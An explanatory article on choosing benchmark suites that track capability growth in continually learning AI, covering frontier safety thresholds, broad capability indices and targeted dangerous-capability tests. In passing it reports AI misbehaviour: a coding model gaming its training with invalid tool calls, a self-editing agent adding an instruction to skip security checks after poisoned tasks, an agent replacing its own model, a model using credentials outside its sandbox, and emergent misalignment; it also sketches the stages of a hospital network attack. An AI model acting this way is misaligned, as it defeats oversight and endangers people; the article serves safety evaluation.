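# Choosing benchmark suites that reveal capability growth in continually learning AI

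## How continual learning changes what a benchmark score means

In continual learning, an AI system improves from experience after its release. It may change the numbers inside its model, or keep notes, procedures and other material from one task to the next. Either way, the system people use in December differs from the one its developer tested in June, and the June score describes only the earlier version. This matters most for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a system needs. Most research on continual learning deals with what a system loses when it learns something new, but anyone watching for danger needs to know what it has gained.

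### Benchmarks and the frozen model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. MATH-500, for instance, consists of 500 math problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. A suite is a group of benchmarks that an evaluator chooses and runs together, since no single benchmark covers every ability of interest. An aggregate score, or index, combines several results into one number, often by averaging them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the coding model Composer 2.5, reports both a benchmark score and an index. It gives the model's result on CursorBench, which the model's maker built to imitate the terse requests of working programmers, and its standing on the Coding Agent Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

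A benchmark score remains meaningful after the test only if the system doesn't change. The core of a language model normally stays the same once training ends. It is a neural network, made of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the model behaves usefully. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers then freeze the weights, so a user who praises or corrects an answer doesn't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember somebody, it is reading from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file.

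Safety testing relies heavily on the assumption that a model's weights stay fixed. A columnist in Mint argued in October 2026 that this is why safety evaluations take place before release, and why regulators accept the computing power used in training, or the number of a model's weights, as a stand-in for its ability. A small model that kept learning could become more capable than its size suggests and still fall below any such threshold. The column opens with a case from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a model with one billion weights went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70% of them after training on notes it had written for itself. That is a steep gain, but on one narrow set of tasks, so it is weak evidence about general ability. The column also attributes the whole problem to changing weights, but a system can gain abilities while its weights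 stay fixed.

### Where a released system can learn

Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and founder of the company RELAI, named three places in a 2026 talk that AI Engineer summarised: the model, the software around it, and memory. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey, give a finer division. They write everything that persists in a system at time *t* as

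Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ), with Aₜ = (Mₜ, Kₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ, …)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and B for the computing base it runs on. A consists of the memories (M), skills (K), tools (T) and workflows (W) that the agent keeps between tasks. A benchmark score can change when any of these terms changes, and freezing the model fixes only θ.

The clearest case of weights that change through use comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated March 2026 by a Daily Dose of Data Science course), describes how Cursor retrains its Composer model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Each cycle takes about five hours and begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, computes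 an adjustment to all the weights, runs the new version through its test suites and, if the results are good, puts it into service. Cursor used a similar loop for an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as the programmer types. Rolling out a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor uses those five hours to test for regressions, meaning signs that the new version is worse than the last. The gains it reports come from a live comparison among users: the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how well the model served its customers. They don't measure whether any version could do something new and dangerous, which Cursor's account doesn't address. Cursor does report that the loop taught the model unwanted behaviour. Composer learned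 to issue invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples and so never penalised them.

Like Cursor, Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, retrains models on feedback from their use at work. It retrains its customers' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Inc. Russia lists Nvidia and the legal-AI company Harvey among Trajectory's clients, and reports that the founders insist on human control of the retraining. The laboratories that build the most capable models do not appear, from outside, to be doing the same. A short check of the news from October to December 2026, which did not cover xAI, found none that had shipped weight updates learned from use.

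*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), a Google paper, proposes that a model alternate between two phases. While "awake", the model holds new information in short-term components. While "asleep", it takes no input, moves part of that information into new long-term weights, and then trains on examples it has generated. Google Research (2026) presented the method to a wider public on October 27. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the experiments used open models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, that the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users, and that Google has announced no product.

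Memory, by contrast, is already in ordinary use. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories in April 2024. A year later it added a background process that builds memories out of past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduces a larger version of that process for 2026. Meta's Muse Wonder models, new in October 2026, also keep information across conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*. Much of what a chatbot stores this way is about its user, such as their camera model or their dislike of crowded restaurants, so OpenAI judges the feature by whether ChatGPT recalls such facts, follows preferences and recognizes when a trip is over.

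Agents store something closer to know-how. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic launched a process, also called dreaming, for the agents that developers run on its platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that dreaming reads an agent's memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and stale entries, and builds a new memory from what is left. It looks for recurring mistakes and for workflows that several agents have arrived at separately. Developers can approve the changes or let them take effect automatically. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Harvey's agents, which retained workarounds for particular file types and tools, completed about six times as many tasks in Harvey's own tests. Neither company gives the baseline,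 so the size of the gain is hard to judge, and Anthropic still labels dreaming a research preview. But because the gain came from text in a memory store, a test of the model without that store would have missed all of it.

A skill here is a procedure that an agent writes down and reuses. Nous Research says its open-source *Hermes Agent* creates skills from experience and improves them as it works. Feizi counts skills as part of the surrounding software, while Gong and colleagues list them beside memory. For testing, this classification matters less than the fact that skills outlast the task. A system's learned state is everything it keeps from experience outside its weights, including memories, notes, skills and workflow rules.

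That leaves the scaffold, the software around the model, which consists of standing instructions, tools, and the code that decides what happens next. During a test, the scaffold is usually called the harness. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* shows developers how a scaffold can improve from experience. A sample agent analyses the finances of invented companies, and the developer records its steps and adds comments from people and from a model. The developer then turns the comments into tests, a ranking tool proposes changes to the harness, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes them. Companies also use such loops in practice. Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, describes one that feeds user comments back into the agents of Warp, a maker of developer tools.

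Systems that rewrite their own scaffold with less direction are still mostly found in research. One is Hyperagents, in which a supervising agent edits both a working agent and its own method of making edits. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that guided those edits. In response, the supervising agent added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had never seen, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. So what a system learns from one set of tasks can affect its behavior on quite different ones, and can persist after the original tasks are gone.

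### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that keeps learning can also lose abilities through catastrophic forgetting, in which "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). This happens because many abilities share the same weights, so adjusting the weights for a new task also changes ones that an old task depends on. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may suffer more from it. Developers limit the damage by mixing old training material with the new, or by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation). When a model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, it lost the earlier languages with standard methods but lost almost nothing with Google's sleep method.

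Gong and colleagues warn against treating forgetting, which is a loss of ability, as a loss of safety. A model may forget some chemistry without becoming less safe, or keep every ability but stop refusing harmful requests. Performance can also drop for reasons outside the model's weights. Pu and colleagues note that a growing stock of skills can make the right one harder to find and lower an agent's results. A falling score is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned nothing.

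### The reference checkpoint and the snapshot

To see growth in a system that keeps moving, an evaluator needs copies that do not move. A reference checkpoint is a frozen copy of the system from before the adaptation, kept for comparison. A snapshot is a frozen copy of the learning system, weights and learned state together, taken at a given moment for testing. In the notation of Gong and colleagues the reference checkpoint is S₀ and the snapshot is Sₜ. If *f* is the score on some benchmark, then the change since the reference is

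f(Sₜ) − f(S₀)

and a positive difference, measured under the same conditions on both sides, is a gain. Keeping the old system is worth more than keeping its old scores. A benchmark that appears a year after release has no score on file for the original, and only a working copy can supply one.

A preprint from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities illustrates the comparison, though not in these terms. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment that gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of marked practice problems and a programming workspace. The model could test its edits before submitting or withdrawing them. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. Every session began from the original weights, so each gain has the same known starting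 point. The evidence covers only one model family and only mathematics, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

The age of the checkpoint used for comparison also matters. Cursor checks for regressions by comparing each new version with the one before it. At one version every five hours, a week could produce more than thirty versions, each too similar to the previous one for any test to tell them apart, while the total change from first to last grew large. Comparing new versions with a fixed, older checkpoint would detect that change.

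The weights are easy to copy, but a full copy of the system also needs its learned state and, if the system has rewritten its scaffold, the current scaffold. Some products already help with this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that traces each memory to the agent and session it came from and lets a developer return to an earlier version. Dreaming, which builds a new memory, also leaves the old one intact. An evaluator who has both versions can run the same model with and without what it has learned. These tools don't help if nobody knows that the system has changed, and an update may come unannounced. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports a controlled experiment from September 2026 in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on.

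Even a careful comparison of the two copies can miss growth in three ways. The reference checkpoint may already score close to the maximum, which leaves a better system little room to score higher. The system may have improved in one domain and forgotten things in others, so that the losses cancel the gain in an average score. Or the test may never exercise what the system has learned, either because it contains no task of the right kind or because the evaluator ran the model without the memory that holds the new ability.

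## Deciding which abilities the suite must track

Evaluators cannot test a learning system for everything, so they start from harm when choosing which abilities to track. They name a serious harm the system could cause or help someone cause, work out the steps that lead to it, and find a metric that would rise as the system got better at those steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) calls such a metric a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and argues that developers should tie each indicator to a required strength of safeguards. The value at which that requirement takes effect is called a threshold.

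### A network attack, from harm to score

Suppose the harm is that intruders shut down a hospital group's computers for a week. The attack takes roughly six steps, and an evaluator can test most of the abilities they require separately in a closed laboratory network.

| Step | Ability it calls on | What an evaluator can count |
|---|---|---|
| Map the machines that face the internet | Gathering and sorting information | Share of machines correctly identified |
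| Find a flaw in one of them | Reading code and settings | Share of known flaws rediscovered |
| Turn the flaw into a way in | Programming and debugging | Share of flaws with a working exploit |
| Gain an administrator's rights | Diagnosing an unfamiliar system | Share of test machines fully taken over |
| Reach the machines that matter | Planning and keeping track over many hours | Machines reached in a simulated network |
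| Disable them before staff respond | Acting quickly and unnoticed | Whether the simulated service stops |

Let pᵢ be the chance that the system completes step *i* once it has completed the steps before it. The chance of the whole attack is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If an attack has six steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in about 5% of attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds in 12%, and at 90% in 53%. Success on the full attack therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. An evaluator who ran ten full attempts would expect half a success at 60% per step and about one at 70%, too small a difference to notice. Short tests of a single step are quick enough to run by the hundred, and over 300 items a rise from 60% to 70% would be easy to see. Real attackers retry failed steps and look for other ways in, so these percentages are only illustrative,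 but step scores would still rise before the score for the whole attack.

The steps don't all deserve equal attention. Raising one step's success rate from 10% to 20% doubles the chance of the whole attack, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases that chance by only an eighth. Finding flaws already looks like a strong step for the best models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in the company's own benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If that score were the success rate for the second step, raising it to 100% would increase the chance of the whole attack by only about 12%, so growth in the weaker steps would add more danger.

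Which score rises first also depends on what the system learns from. A model that retrains on programmers' sessions gets most of its practice in reading and writing code, so its scores for finding and exploiting flaws should rise first. An agent that maintains a company's computers practises diagnosing unfamiliar machines and working across a network, so the share of test machines it fully takes over will probably rise first. An evaluator who tested only that agent's bug-finding could miss the growth.

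### The thresholds that developers and regulators use

OpenAI's cyber thresholds come closest to this case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, and aims to give each area a threat model and measurable thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones.

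Those general definitions give an evaluator nothing to count, but OpenAI's account of the Critical level for cyberattack is more specific. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced the first model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. An evaluator could build a test from that description after deciding how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. OpenAI also relied on judgement, and in August it had concluded from test results and expert assessments only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The levels may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had begun to revise the framework that month.

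Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon, when the team would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

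These details specify which people to compare, but not how large a difference counts. Nobody can run the full experiment, so tests must use safe stand-ins for parts of the work. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

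Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles. Anthropic distinguishes the second condition from a doubling in researchers' productivity. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, so "effective scale" grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling relative to both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.

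Deciding whether the threshold had been met depended on judgement, even with a number available. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, though it did not think its newest model had met the threshold.

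Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It describes the levels in words and gives no test scores. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers have to assess these risks and set the levels themselves.

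This vagueness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found that none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks. Even so, anyone building a suite today can take the subjects to test from these documents but will have to supply most of the numerical thresholds. It is best to set these before testing, because people can easily explain away a score once they know it.

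### Why autonomy and AI research recur

Two abilities appear on most of these lists even though neither is a harm in itself. One is long autonomous work, which is part of many routes to harm. In the hospital attack, a system that loses track after an hour needs an expert beside it, and the supply of experts limits the number of attacks. Autonomy also matters when no human attacker is involved. Anthropic has a threshold for systems with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", enough to make sabotage leading to catastrophe plausible. OpenAI gives long-range autonomy the lower status of a research category, for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

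The other is AI research. Anthropic tracks it because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly, and OpenAI adds that self-improvement could make AI systems harder for people to control. A continually learning agent that gets better at improving agents may also improve its own scaffold or memory, and then every other score in the suite could start to rise faster.

### Which abilities earn a place

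A suite has limited room, so an evaluator needs criteria for leaving abilities out. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI counts a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The weak point is the requirement that the danger be measurable, because the lack of a test doesn't make a danger smaller. An evaluator who applied the rule strictly would drop the abilities that most need new tests. OpenAI keeps some of these abilities in its research categories.

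An ability belongs in the suite for a learning system if a gain in it would raise the expected harm, which is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. This criterion favours the steps of an attack that the system does badly over those it already does well. It also favours abilities that experts now supply, because a system that supplies them lets more people carry out the attack.

The evaluator should also ask whether the system could learn the ability from its data and feedback. Cursor's coding model could plausibly learn to find security flaws from programmers' reactions to its edits, but those reactions offer little practice in growing bacteria. The evaluator could therefore test biology less often in such a system, but should not drop it, because learning can spread to unrelated work, as it did in the Hyperagents experiment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and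 colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update themselves from experience, cites evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. That evidence concerns safety more than ability, so it is still unclear how far dangerous skills spread from harmless work.

Finally, the suite may include an ability because it gives earlier warning than the one that does the damage, as the single steps of the network attack do. AI research lacks such a sign. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend reveals faster progress, the research behind it has already taken place, and Anthropic has admitted to investors that it overlooked an acceleration until afterwards. A precursor can also raise false alarms, since a better score on one step means little while another step still blocks the attack. The suite should therefore include both the dangerous ability and its precursor.

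### Growth in abilities nobody listed

All of this assumes that someone has thought of the harm. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance. The main argument for tracking all broad growth is that a system becoming more capable in general may be gaining a dangerous ability that is on no list, and a general measure might reveal it.

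OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the industry agree on shared thresholds, with a measure called perplexity as one basis alongside other evaluations, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

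perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers it the closest approximation to a model's IQ.

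Those who would track only threshold abilities can answer that developers can't tell from a general score what to do. The score might rise because the system writes better poetry or because it writes better malware, and only better malware calls for stronger cyber safeguards. Developers also expect useful updates to raise general ability, so an alarm tied to it would go off constantly. On this view, developers should fix an incomplete list of abilities by adding to it. Supporters of broad tracking can reply that developers can add an ability only after someone notices the danger, which may be too late for a system that changes every week.

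Perplexity is a poor measure for a learning system. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity can also miss learning that takes place outside the weights. An agent that writes itself an excellent procedure for breaking into networks predicts ordinary text exactly as well as before, so its perplexity doesn't change.

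The argument for broad tracking still holds despite these faults, because an evaluator can choose a broad measure that tests the whole system, including its memory. But a broad measure is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a threshold. If general scores rise and no listed ability explains why, the evaluator should find out which tasks improved and read any skills and notes the system has added. Evaluators still need tests of particular abilities to make decisions about safeguards.

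### Ability and disposition

A learning system may also produce more dangerous output without learning to do anything new. Ability is what a system can do when it makes a full effort, while disposition is what it tends to do when asked or given the chance. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and gives a usable answer to 40% of the rest, so that it produces harmful answers to 4% of all requests. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 50% and changes nothing else, that figure rises to 20%, even though the model's ability is the same.

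Training can accidentally change how readily a model complies with harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that after models were trained only on harmless answers, their compliance with harmful requests ranged from 5% to 69%, depending on how the training questions were written. Ability can also rise while misbehavior falls. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding flaws in Firefox. Yet in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), it used files or credentials from outside in only 3.1% of cases, down from 21%. This improvement is less certain than it looks, because the new model also suspected more often that it was being tested.

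*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that records these changes separately. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. The effect first appeared when GPT-4o, trained only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers trained each of eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers.

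They then gave every model 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight kinds of bad behavior, both before and after training. They left out items about the training topic, drew ten responses to each free-form question, and had two other models grade them from 0 to 100 for behavior and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned only if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for behavior, so confused answers did not inflate the result. The team measured refusals and general capability separately. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behavior, which suggests that the increase in the other models came from the bad training answers rather than from the questions or from training itself. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed.

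The design is useful here, although Domingues and colleagues measured capability to make sure that a loss of it wasn't mistaken for bad behavior, while someone looking for growth has to make sure that a change in behavior isn't mistaken for a gain in capability. That requires tests in which refusals don't affect the score, such as harmless tasks that demand the same skill, or tests of the snapshot and the reference checkpoint with both models' safeguards removed. For its vulnerability benchmark, Anthropic switched off the safeguards of the older Opus 5.5 before comparing it with Mythos 5.2. Opus scored 81.3%, and refusals by its safeguards can't explain why Mythos did better.

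## Choosing between broad benchmarks and targeted dangerous-capability tests

A broad benchmark measures general ability across many domains, and it may be one test or an index of dozens. A targeted test covers one route to serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Targeted tests cost more, and each harm needs its own set. A broad index could replace targeted tests if dangerous abilities always rose with general ability. Researchers see roughly that pattern when they compare separately trained models, but it may not hold for one model that keeps learning.

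### How a broad index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model so that evaluators can compare models over long periods. A single benchmark is poorly suited to this because the best models soon score near the maximum and evaluators move to a harder test, which leaves old and new models with no test in common.

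Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index. Each AI model has one ability value, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is shallower when the questions vary more in difficulty, so scores climb more slowly and over a wider range of ability.

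Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. No model had scores on every benchmark, but enough models had scores on the same benchmarks to place them all on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

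GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, has an ability of 2.65, so with those two values its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93%. The original GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, has a predicted score of 83%. The ability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap of 1.05 between these two equals almost two years of progress, but it changes the predicted score on this easy test by only ten percentage points. The published index rescales these abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

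One number per model predicts scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. The exceptions matter more when looking for a particular ability. In Epoch AI's published data, versions of Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have index values of about 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% on the same set of competition mathematics problems. Chance explains some of that spread, but the index value alone could not have shown which of the three was strong at mathematics.

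To get an index value for a snapshot of a learning system, an evaluator has to run the tests, because nobody else has a copy of that snapshot. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks. The evaluator can then hold the published difficulties and slopes fixed and estimate C for both the snapshot and the reference checkpoint. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that makes this comparison easier to interpret, because the index can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that OpenAI's Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies one weakness in the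 new method, which is how it handles perfect scores.

Ho and colleagues also excluded systems with software tuned for a single benchmark, such as the many scaffolds built for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. This was reasonable, because evaluators rarely run such systems on anything else and the results would distort the scale. But an agent that has spent months building up its own skills and workflow rules is much like those systems, so the published index values of released models are a poor guide to its capability.

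Ho and colleagues also tried using the index to detect accelerations in progress. In simulations, they could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a prompt for further investigation and combining it with other evidence. Their simulations drew on a stream of new models from many developers, and an evaluator following one system would have far less data.

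### Whether dangerous abilities follow general ability

Some older evidence supports the idea that a broad index might stand in for targeted tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared the results of AI safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of these benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. They worried that developers could present gains in general ability as progress in safety. The same finding suggests that, for someone watching for danger, some tests labelled as safety benchmarks add little to a broad index. However, the models in that comparison are now more than two years old, and the study covered many kinds of safety benchmarks, few of which tested attack skills.

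Newer work supports a strong general factor with some specialisation. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first closely matches the index. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The index's errors follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its ability value predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train for different strengths.

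All of these results compare models that developers trained separately. For a continually learning system, evaluators need to know whether a change in its general score predicts a change in its dangerous abilities. The relationship between the two can be very different across separate models than within one system over time. For example, height predicts weight fairly well across adults, but an adult who gains weight doesn't grow taller.

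A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a system's ability at cyberattack is

d = C + e

where C is its general ability and e is whatever is specific to the domain, such as practice at writing exploits. Separately trained models differ widely in C, because a developer who spends more on data and computing power improves nearly everything at once. If C varies among them with a standard deviation of 10 points, and e varies independently with a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between d and C is 10 / √(10² + 4²) = 0.93. Now consider one system that goes through many updates on narrow work. If the updates typically change C by 1 point and e by 4, the correlation between the changes in d and in C is 1 / √(1² + 4²) = 0.24. The numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. A correlation among models mostly reflects the large differences in C, and narrow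 training may hardly touch C.

How far the link weakens depends on what the system learns from. Learning from varied work, like that of Cursor's users, might raise general scores too, while an agent that only looks for weaknesses in one company's network would probably improve much less at other tasks. Researchers have little direct evidence on either case because they have mostly compared finished models rather than followed one model through its updates.

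The choice of benchmarks makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, only Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is clearly about cybersecurity. Suppose a system scores 50% on all 38, each with a slope of 1, and then learns enough about hacking to score 80% on Cybench while its other scores stay the same. The single ability value that best fits the new results predicts a score of 50.8% on every test, a rise of about 0.03 units in ability. At the usual pace of 0.55 units a year, this large gain in hacking would look like three weeks of ordinary progress, even though the system has forgotten nothing, because the fit averages the gain over all 38 benchmarks.

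An evaluator can recover some of the lost information by looking at the benchmarks one domain at a time. For its domain-specific indices, Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from the tests in one domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. The cyber index adds 34 benchmarks that the general index lacks. Epoch AI warns that these indices can't show long-term trends in a domain, because its method makes each of them rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump, however, and comparing a snapshot's domain index with its reference checkpoint's would show whether one domain had moved ahead of the rest.

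### Targeted tests, from cheap to costly

The cheapest targeted test is a set of questions written by experts. A current example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories and allows more than one correct answer to a question. If a set of 300 questions takes 5,000 tokens per answer, running it uses 1.5 million tokens and costs $7.50 at an assumed price of $5 per million, so an evaluator could afford to run it after every update. Most of the expense is paying specialists to write the questions. A high score shows that the system has knowledge for which people would otherwise need an expert, but not that they could use it. If the system tried and didn't refuse, a low score is fairly good evidence that it can't yet advise on the subject, though the same model might do better with a search tool or its own notes.

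Agentic tasks give the system a computer and a goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has a suite of short cyber tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or $12.50 at the same assumed price. More realistic tasks cost more. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out how to exploit flaws by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users. A user who visited a web page built by the model would have exposed files on their computer.

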